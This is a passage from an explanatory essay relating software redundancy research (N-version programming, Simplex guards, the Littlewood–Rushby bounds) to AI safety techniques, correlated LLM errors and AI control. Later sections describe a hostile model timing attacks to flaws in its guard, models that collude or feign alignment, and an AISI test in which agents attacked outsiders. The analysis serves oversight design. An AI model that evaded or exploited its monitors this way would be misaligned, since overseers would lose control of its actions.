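Avižienis and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the published method, and that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults, but only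 failures affect a voter, and quite different faults can cause failures on the same input. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs written under a stricter process and also rejected the hypothesis that such programs fail independently.

The choice of problem may have exaggerated the effect. Bishop, in *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995), describes a mechanism called *error masking*. Suppose a program outputs "true" if any of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition can affect the output only when all the others are false. Since two versions receive the same inputs, their mistakes show up at the same moments, even if the mistakes are unrelated. The anti-missile problem contains many such combinations, and Bishop calls it something of a worst case for masking. But NASA's programs had little scope for masking and still failed together,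 largely because the programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem in similar ways.

Better development can reduce shared faults. Bishop reports fewer of them in later experiments, in which a coordinator sent every correction of the specification to all the teams. Testing alone may be less useful. In one German experiment with reactor software, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, 10 of them from the specification. Testing had mostly removed the faults least likely to be shared.

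### Why independent teams produce dependent failures

Eckhardt and Lee had published a theoretical explanation in 1985. In their model, θ(*x*) is the probability that a program chosen at random from all those a team might write from a given specification fails on input *x*, so it measures how difficult that input is. For an input drawn at random from the operational profile, a program chosen this way fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty.

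Now let two teams work in complete isolation. On any particular input *x*, one team's success or failure says nothing about the other's, so both programs fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is positive unless every input is equally difficult. Failures can therefore be correlated even when the teams work entirely independently. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

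Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that each of two programs has a 10 percent chance of failing on any hard input, and that neither fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. But both fail on 1 percent of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000 overall, a hundred times the rate expected under independence.

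A vote among three such programs fails on 2.8 percent of hard inputs, or 2.8 inputs in 10,000 overall. That overall failure rate is 3.6 times lower than a single program's, but it would be more than 300 times lower if the programs failed independently. On the hardest inputs, voting can make failure more likely. If 60 percent of programs fail on an input, a vote among three fails 64.8 percent of the time.

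Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each has its own difficulty function, θ<sub>A</sub> or θ<sub>B</sub>. The chance that both programs fail becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>θ<sub>B</sub>] = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>).

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If programs written with method A fail only on one set of inputs, and programs written with method B fail only on a separate set, a pair with one program from each never fails together, which is better than independence. Bishop describes real faults that behaved this way in programs for a reactor protection system. One program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so at least one program was always right.

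The formula gives engineers a reason to make teams work differently as well as separately, but it does not show which differences will help. In the same reactor experiment, some pairs of faults coincided far less often than they would if they were independent, and others far more often.

### AI agents as the programmers

N-version programming is expensive because it requires paying for several versions of the same program. AI coding agents remove most of that cost, and two research groups have recently tested whether programs written by these agents fail independently. Both groups explicitly build on Knight and Leveson's experiment.

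*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment in June 2026 with the original specification, using 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on the million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, 115 coincident failures would have been expected. Ron and colleagues observed 429, or 3.7 times as many.

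The agents' most common mistake was geometric, as were several of the students' mistakes. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs by different agents in different languages. In 81 of the 146 pairs where the languages differed and both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

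Ron and colleagues also formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took majority votes. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. They call this clear evidence in favour of N-version programming with coding agents, but one program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 programs average 173 failures. The median is zero for both single programs and groups.

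Of all the groups, 11,844 (68 percent) never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. But 10,296 of those groups contained at least two flawless programs, which would outvote any third. Of the 7,000 groups with two or three faulty members, 1,548 (22 percent) still got every answer right. Voting among these programs therefore protected well against one bad program, but much less well once a majority had faults.

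Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (July 2026) covered many more problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to 12 models, in five languages and with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed basic tests. The remaining programs solved a problem completely 88 percent of the time on their own, 90 percent when three voted and 91 percent when five voted.

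To separate the benefit of diversity from the quality of the programs, Nogueira and colleagues calculated the gain that voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently, and the share of that gain that voting actually produced.

| Versions in the vote | Share of the possible gain, three versions | Share of the possible gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All versions | 43% | 44% |
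| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
| Same language | 37% | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, which fits the Littlewood and Miller formula if different models tend to fail on different inputs. Asking the same model for an unconventional solution made little difference. Failures also coincided more strongly on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This is a problem for safety because engineers add redundancy largely to deal with unusual conditions.

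Some of the apparent diversity was superficial. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared the same underlying mistake of using a grid's dimensions and ignoring how its values were arranged. The best single model, GPT-OSS, solved 98 percent of the problems for which it produced acceptable programs, and no mixture beat it. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models. Contest problems have unusually clear specifications, so shared misunderstandings may be more common in ordinary software.

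### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

AI developers openly borrowed defence in depth from older fields. Ee and colleagues adapted it for frontier AI in October 2023, drawing on nuclear safety and cybersecurity. They quoted the US nuclear regulator's principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". OpenAI has since listed defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind cites it in its plans for preventing misuse.

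In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (October 2025), Dung and Mai ask whether layered AI safety techniques would fail together. In their example, ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they coincide perfectly. Dung and Mai write that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had focused on which AI safety techniques share failure modes.

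They examined seven techniques:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgments, in the hope that it will do better than its supervisor.
- *Debate* has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
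- *Representation engineering* finds and changes the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split hard tasks into parts for AI helpers, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

They checked each technique against seven conditions that might defeat it. Safety measures might be so burdensome that developers skip them. AI abilities might become extreme or jump suddenly. A model might start to deceive its trainers early in its development. AI systems meant to check each other might collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Judging an answer might be about as hard as producing it. A model might generalise dangerously from its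 alignment training, for example by behaving well only in situations like those it was trained on. "Yes" in the table means the condition threatens the technique.

| Technique | Cost | Ability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
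| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training share five weaknesses, so using them together may add little. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only bad generalisation clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining the two, though they acknowledge that nobody knows whether debate works in practice.

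The matrix records judgments from the literature, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They contradict it in places in their discussion, where they write that growing abilities do threaten Scientist AI and that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to both deception and collusion. The two techniques rated best in the matrix are also among the least tried, so their weaknesses may not have been found yet.

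A shared "yes" also does not measure correlation, because it gives neither the probability of the condition nor the probability of failure under it. With those probabilities, the Eckhardt and Lee formula can give the chance that both techniques fail, if *x* stands for an unknown fact about future AI instead of an input to a program. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that models will become deceptive early in training. If they do, two techniques each fail half the time, independently of each other. Otherwise, neither fails. Each technique then has a 5 percent chance of failing overall. Multiplying those two chances gives 0.25 percent, but the chance that both fail is 2.5 percent, ten times as high.

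Dung and Mai do not make this calculation, and they do not cite Eckhardt and Lee, Littlewood and Miller, or Knight and Leveson. From safety engineering they cite a handbook chapter on defence in depth, James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, and two reviews of that model. In Reason's model, an accident happens when the holes in several layers line up. Dung and Mai use this general idea but not the mathematics and experiments that address their central question. Their claim to be first is specifically about AI safety techniques, and is plausible.

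### Correlated errors in language models

Researchers can measure shared failures directly when one language model checks another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. If *c* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, the measure is

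(*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

The similarity measure is zero for independent models and rises towards one as they become more alike. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They found that, among models of similar accuracy from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models judge the free-text answers of other models. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from a small model in its own family correct and 67 percent of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent to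 the small model's 41 percent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In a set of 71 models, the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different companies and architectures.

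Part of this trend could come from mistakes in the answer keys. As models improve, questions with a wrong official answer make up more of their apparent errors, and good models will agree on those questions because both give the right answer. Neither study rules this out, but it would not explain why judges favour models similar to themselves over others of equal accuracy.

In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the case that matters most for oversight, in which two models accept the same false claim and nobody receives a warning. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

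*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

Like Littlewood and Miller's result, this formula is a product plus a covariance. Gorbett and colleagues credit earlier work on combining classifiers but do not cite the research on N-version programming, so they appear to have reached the formula independently of that research. Both versions follow from the definition of covariance.

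Suppose one checker accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent. If their errors are independent, 0.5 percent of false claims get past both. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on five sets of claims. When they used one kind of *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If the two checkers' errors had a correlation of 0.36, about 2.9 percent of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.26, about 2.2 percent would.

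Choosing a checker from another family helped little in practice. With that probe, both models in a pair accepted 9.8 percent of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9 percent when they came from different families. With a second kind of probe, the rate was slightly higher for different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent for the same family. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a developer would learn far more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

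Using probes to read the models' internal activity, instead of relying on their stated answers, reduced shared acceptance of false claims from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes making fewer errors. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the stated answers.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models a pair of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since their answers are then consistent. Software engineers miss shared errors in a similar way when they test two programs against each other and treat every agreement as correct, a practice that Knight and Leveson criticised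 in 1986.

### Why redundancy can still be worthwhile

A second protection can still help despite these findings. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a vote among three. That was a large improvement, but independent failures would have brought the rate down to about 0.000001. Other experiments also found gains, though their sizes varied widely.

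| Experiment | Average improvement from a vote among three |
|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 student programs | About 18-fold |
| NASA, 20 student programs | 4-fold |
| Lyu and He (1993), 12 flight-control programs | 13-fold |
| Ron and colleagues, 48 programs by AI agents | 3-fold |
| Nogueira and colleagues, contest problems | 1.2-fold |

The NASA figure comes from Bishop, and the failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a 30-fold improvement for the same experiment. The averages also combine very different results. According to Bishop, 60 to 80 percent of the NASA groups masked every failure, while about a tenth reduced failures by 20 percent or less. Someone who buys three programs does not know in advance which kind of group they will get.

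If harm occurs only when every protection fails, and the protections do not interfere with each other, the combination is at least as safe as the best protection alone, whether or not their failures are independent. Majority voting does not guarantee this, because two bad programs can outvote a good one. A mixture of models can do worse than GPT-OSS alone for the same reason.

Voting helps most when the programs are already good. Bishop pessimistically assumes that all faulty programs fail in the same way, so that a group of three is safe only if at least two have no faults. If each program is fault-free with probability *q*, the group is safe with probability *q*²(3 − 2*q*). At *q* = 0.5 the group is no better than one program. At *q* = 0.9, using three programs instead of one reduces the risk from 10 percent to 2.8 percent, and at *q* = 0.99 from 1 percent to 0.03 percent. Developers therefore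 can't substitute redundancy for careful work on each version, although the early enthusiasts had hoped they could.

A system that can stop safely gains more from redundant programs. The Airbus flap control disconnects when its two programs disagree, and the railway signals in Gothenburg turn red. Such a pair is dangerous only when both programs are wrong in the same way at the same time. Under Bishop's assumption, a pair of programs that are each fault-free with probability 0.5 is safe 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a vote among three. However, the system also stops whenever one program makes a mistake that the other does not.

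Bishop would often put the diversity somewhere other than in multiple versions of the same program. Programs written from one specification will all reproduce its mistakes, and errors in requirements are a common source of accidents. A nuclear plant combines shutdown rods, borated water and a concrete containment building, which do different jobs and depend on different physics. The nearest equivalent for AI may be to pair a complex model with a simple checker, or to combine very different techniques, such as debate and representation engineering. Adding a second language model from another company is a much weaker form of diversity.

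Developers cannot justify multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards unless they have evidence that the safeguards fail independently. They can instead test the safeguards together, but the zero-failure bound applies to the combination as it would to a single system, so showing that joint failures are very rare could take millions of tests.

Planted misbehaviour gives a rougher measurement with less effort. A developer could collect the cases that the first safeguard misses and count how many the second catches. In the earlier example with hard inputs, the second program is right 99.9 percent of the time overall but only 90 percent of the time when the first has failed, and its value as a backup depends on the lower figure. That figure would be lower still against an attacker or a misaligned model that deliberately looked for cases that defeat both.

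## Runtime guards and AI control

Engineers can pair a complicated program with a guard instead of building a second version of the program. A guard is a separate and usually much simpler component that checks the program's behaviour at run time and can block or replace it. It may be simple enough to have a real chance of containing no dangerous faults. Engineers can then multiply the probability that the program fails by the probability that the guard contains such a fault, without assuming that the two fail independently. AI developers also put guards around their models, but a capable model, unlike an ordinary program, might look for a way past them.

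### The Simplex architecture

After major surgery, a patient may press a button on their infusion pump for more morphine when the pain is bad. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, points out that nobody can verify the patient, yet the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. His solution is to let a simple, trusted component limit what an unverified one can do.

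Sha illustrates this with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one with a proof of correctness. The fast program runs in isolation and can change the list only through a small verified component, which lets it move items but not add, delete or alter them. A checker then reads the list once to check whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct no matter what the fast program does. Sha remarks that this would still be true if a person did the fast sorting.

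Aircraft are harder to guard, because engineers often cannot tell whether a particular steering command is correct. The Simplex architecture checks something easier, namely whether a simple controller could still recover after the command. It comes from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, present it as a way to change control software safely while a system is running. It works as follows:

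1. Engineers build a simple controller that they can verify, and work out its *stability envelope*, the set of states in which it can keep the system stable.
2. While the system runs, a complex controller proposes commands.
3. A monitor predicts the state that each command would lead to.
4. If the predicted state is safely inside the envelope, the system carries out the command, even though nobody has shown that the command is a good one. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

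Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's envelope.

Sha had made the general argument in a 2001 article. According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on the article, Sha found that dividing development effort among diverse versions could make a system more or less reliable, depending on the architecture, and that a simple, reliable core mattered more than the amount of diversity.

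Aviation guidelines accept similar arrangements. ARP 4754 suggests that a system needing the highest level of assurance, Level A, can consist of a Level C component that does the work and a Level A monitor. A later standard, ASTM F3269, covers functions too complex for ordinary certification. The 2017 version applied to unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general under the name *run-time assurance*. Run-time assurance has the same main parts as Simplex: a complex function, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function.

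### What a guard needs

A guard can enforce only what it can check. It cannot directly check whether a car is about to cause an accident, so the designer has to choose something measurable, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The guard also needs something safe to switch to, which may be a shutdown for a reactor but has to keep an aircraft flying.

The switch must also come early enough. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. But if the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, and the complex controller could be accelerating at 3 metres per second squared during that time, the car needs about 57 metres. If the monitor waited until an obstacle was 40 metres away, the car could hit it even if the monitor and brakes worked as designed.

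Sha adds that faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one or the software that connects them. This is why the fast sorting program runs in isolation.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports trouble with several of these conditions in tests of a self-driving golf cart. The cart's safety monitor included a lidar, a laser rangefinder that was supposed to spot obstacles in the camera's blind spot and override the controls. In the laboratory, the lidar sometimes missed such obstacles or misjudged their distance, and its own data showed that the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did. The camera system also sometimes judged an object at a safe distance to be too close, and a single such mistake brought the cart to a complete halt. A purely virtual simulation had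 not revealed these problems, some of which the cramped test room may have caused.

### A guard that might be perfect

Sizewell B, the British nuclear power station, has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages spare components. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so it is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

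Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how the possibility that a component is perfect affects a system's reliability. They call a component *perfect* if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it is used. A component can meet its specification without being perfect, since the specification may be wrong.

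Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the complex system, A, fails on a randomly selected demand. Let *p*<sub>B</sub> be the probability that the simple one, B, is imperfect. This second number is not a failure rate. B either has a dangerous fault or does not, and *p*<sub>B</sub> can be thought of as the share of imperfect systems among all those that similar teams might have built in the same way. The proof is short:

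1. The reactor is safe if A works on this demand, and also if B is perfect. The pair can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. An imperfect B may still work on most demands. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that it fails whenever A does.
3. The existence of a fault somewhere in B says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The probability that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore the product of the two probabilities.

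This gives

P(both fail) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

The pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000 if *p*<sub>A</sub> is 0.001, the figure required of Sizewell B's primary system, and *p*<sub>B</sub> is 0.01, a value Littlewood and Rushby use for illustration.

Two ordinary failure rates cannot be multiplied like this, because both programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference using two urns. One urn contains all the demands that A might meet, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The other contains all the versions of B that engineers might have built, with a black ball for each faulty version. Drawing a black ball from one urn does not affect the chance of drawing one from the other.

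The Littlewood and Miller formula for diverse programs leads to the same result. It gives the chance that both fail as E[θ<sub>A</sub>θ<sub>B</sub>], where θ<sub>B</sub>(*x*) is the probability that a version of B fails on input *x*. Any version that fails on *x* is imperfect, so θ<sub>B</sub>(*x*) can never exceed *p*<sub>B</sub>, however difficult *x* is. Replacing θ<sub>B</sub> with *p*<sub>B</sub> gives the upper bound *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>, which has no covariance term because *p*<sub>B</sub> is constant.

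The drawback is that perfection is a strict standard. A guard that fails once in a million demands is excellent but does not meet it. If final testing or analysis finds even one dangerous fault, Littlewood and Rushby would reject the claim of perfection and replace the whole component.

### Doubts that affect both components

In practice nobody knows *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be connected. If A fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the problem, which would also make B less likely to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* that some fault affects both components, such as a mistaken safety requirement, and assuming that the system always fails if there is one. The bound becomes

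*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>,

where *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are the assessor's estimates when there is no such fault. If *C* is one in 100,000, the illustrative figures above give a total of about two in 100,000, half of it from shared faults.

One in 100,000 is also the lowest probability that UK guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems. With *C* at that limit, no amount of work on either component could establish the probability of one in ten million that Littlewood and Strigini reported as the requirement for Sizewell B. Littlewood and Rushby think such a gap may mean either that claims of very high reliability deserve scepticism, or that *C* is too crude because it combines real shared faults with connections that exist only in the assessor's beliefs.

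Littlewood and Povyakalo derived another method, which avoids *C* and which they describe as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95 percent confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below one in 10,000, and 90 percent confident of the same for *p*<sub>B</sub>, can be at least 85 percent confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. That leaves up to 15 percent doubt, which would be far too much for a reactor.

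Testing is also poor evidence of perfection, since a long run without failures could equally mean that the guard fails extremely rarely. Zhao and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. They call a guard *quasi-perfect* if its probability of failure on demand is below some tiny number ε. If *p*<sub>B</sub> is now the probability that the guard is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

ε × (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>) + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

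If ε is one in a million and *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> keep their earlier values, the bound rises by only about a tenth, to 1.1 in 100,000.

### The cost of false alarms

A guard that can stop a system can also stop it unnecessarily. In a power station, an unnecessary shutdown mostly costs money, but a false alarm in an aircraft can be dangerous. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, a rate that the designers of one of its monitors had considered physically implausible. The monitor was therefore set to treat such a reading as a data link failure, and it triggered a reset. The main instrument displays went blank for a while when the pilots most needed them.

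Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked exactly as specified. Its designers had chosen a poor sign of a failed data link, so even a flawless implementation would have had the same effect. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, this was a failure of validation, and verifying the monitor more thoroughly would not have helped.

Trying to prevent false alarms can cause failures too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among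 the tanks, which would have shown the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to trigger false alarms.

They include both kinds of failure in one formula for the risk per hour of a system with a monitor:

*c*<sub>1</sub> × (*M*<sub>1</sub> + *F*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>1</sub>) + *c*<sub>2</sub> × (*M*<sub>2</sub> + *F*<sub>2</sub> × *P*<sub>2</sub>).

The first part covers missed dangers. Each causes a loss of *c*<sub>1</sub>, A behaves dangerously at rate *F*<sub>A</sub>, and *P*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss dangerous behavior. The second part covers false alarms. Each causes a loss of *c*<sub>2</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub> is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause them, and *F*<sub>2</sub> is the rate at which they would occur if it had such a fault. *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are the rates at which shared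 components, such as sensors, cause missed dangers and false alarms, respectively.

A reliable main component keeps the first part small but doesn't reduce the second, because a false alarm can happen at any moment. Littlewood and Rushby estimate that a *P*<sub>1</sub> of one in a thousand would already be very useful. If false alarms have serious consequences, *P*<sub>2</sub> may have to be as low as one in a million, unless testing also shows that *F*<sub>2</sub> is small.

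The same arithmetic applies to a guard on a chatbot. Suppose one query in a million is dangerous, and the guard catches every dangerous query but also blocks one harmless query in a thousand. Out of a billion queries, it would block 1,000 dangerous ones and about a million harmless ones. Staff who reviewed the blocked queries would find about one dangerous query in every thousand.

### Guards for AI models

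Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend trusting machine-learned components as little as possible and surrounding them with guards. They are blunter in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), where they call aligning opaque AI systems "an intractable problem". They want developers to concentrate instead on using AI safely, and would treat the model as an untrusted black box and check it from outside.

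This works best when the task resembles Sha's sorting example. A model may need great ingenuity to find a mathematical proof, but a small program can check each step. A filter that lets an agent connect only to a short list of addresses also enforces a simple property, and engineers might make it small enough to have a real chance of perfection. In AISI's July test, agents with open internet access acted against outsiders. Such a filter would have blocked many of the actions available to them, but not messages sent through a permitted site, because it checks only the address and cannot distinguish a download from an attack.

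Many other tasks have no simple check. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. A few hundred lines of ordinary code also can't determine whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a weapon, so the guard is likely to be another AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept guards that rely on machine learning, preferably ones that differ from the main system and are demonstrably more reliable, but do not think they can have strong assurance.

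The 2012 theorem shows how much this matters, although Littlewood and Rushby did not apply it to neural networks. A network trained to recognise dangerous output is unlikely to be perfect, and once someone finds one dangerous output that it misses, *p*<sub>B</sub> is 1 and the bound is just *p*<sub>A</sub>, the same as with no guard.

The guard can still be useful. In the earlier example with hard inputs, the second program catches nine-tenths of the first one's failures, but the theorem does not reflect this benefit if the second program is certain to have a fault somewhere. A developer can measure how many of the model's failures such a guard catches, but that is an ordinary reliability test, with the usual limits.

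Quasi-perfection does not help much either. A developer would need about three million varied examples without a miss to show by testing alone that a guard misses fewer than one dangerous output in a million. The main model's own reliability also does not reduce the first term of the bound, so a larger ε quickly weakens the whole bound.

Retraining a guard makes older evidence about it less useful. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a neural network to separate ordinary network traffic from attacks, a typical job for a guard. With additional training data, its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 percent. But of 170,603 test cases, it now misclassified 784 that it had previously classified correctly, and these made up nearly half of its remaining errors. If another safeguard had depended on the network in just those cases, retraining could have caused both to fail together. Engineers who replace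 a verified guard know they have to verify the new one, but a better average score can make retraining look harmless.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* proposes monitoring neural networks in aerospace while they run, using statistical analysis and explicit rules, because verification often provides only weak guarantees. The test case is a network that uses a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. The monitor checks for breaches of a safety boundary and for certain camera failures. Detecting these is a much narrower problem than judging whether a model's answer is harmful.

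### When the model may be hostile

Classical guards protect against components that break, contain mistakes or meet unexpected conditions. AI control also covers components that deliberately try to get past the guard. Nobody can yet establish what a model is trying to do, so researchers in this area want safeguards that would hold even if the model were hostile, whether or not they believe it is.

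Sha's sorting system would pass this test if the isolation held. It works whatever the fast program does, including deliberate sabotage, because the checker examines everything that matters about the result. The Simplex monitor has a similar strength if its envelope is correct. Problems arise when a safety argument depends on probabilities.

Step 3 of the Littlewood and Rushby proof assumes that A is equally likely to fail whether or not B has a fault. This is reasonable for reactor software, which has no information about what is connected to the other shutdown system. A capable model, however, might misbehave only when it has found a flaw in its guard. Suppose that 1 percent of guards are imperfect, and that the model attacks on a tenth of demands if its guard is imperfect and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is one in 1,000, the same as for Sizewell B's primary system. The theorem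 would bound the failure rate of the model and guard together at one in 100,000, but the true rate is one in 1,000, because every attack succeeds.

The theorem still holds if a model aims its attacks at the guard's weak points, because Littlewood and Rushby already assume that an imperfect guard misses every failure. The product is wrong only if the model attacks *more often* because a weak point exists.

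A weaker guarantee still holds even then. A perfect guard never fails, so the chance that the system will ever fail is at most *p*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that the guard is imperfect, regardless of the model's knowledge or goals. If *p*<sub>B</sub> is 0.01, that is at most a 1 percent chance over the whole life of the system. The model's good record does not lower this bound. The guard must also check the right property, leave no route around it, and be safe from tampering. If the model helped to write or review the guard's code, the estimate of *p*<sub>B</sub> must also allow for sabotage of that code.

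The theorem therefore provides no assurance when the guard is a neural network and the model is hostile. Control researchers have to rely on experiments, and the results depend on whether the attacks tested are as good as the ones a hostile model would find.

Bloomfield and Rushby include AI systems with contrary goals among the hazards, and discuss models that only pretend to be aligned. But they doubt the more extreme scenarios, and in October 2025 they called existential threats from AI remote and a distraction from the harm that "fairly good" systems might do together with people. AISI's test nine months later did not involve a threat on that scale, so it does not refute them, but it did show a current model attacking outsiders. Designers of guards now have a reason to plan for a component that behaves like an opponent, even without assuming superintelligence.

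### Malicious and Byzantine faults

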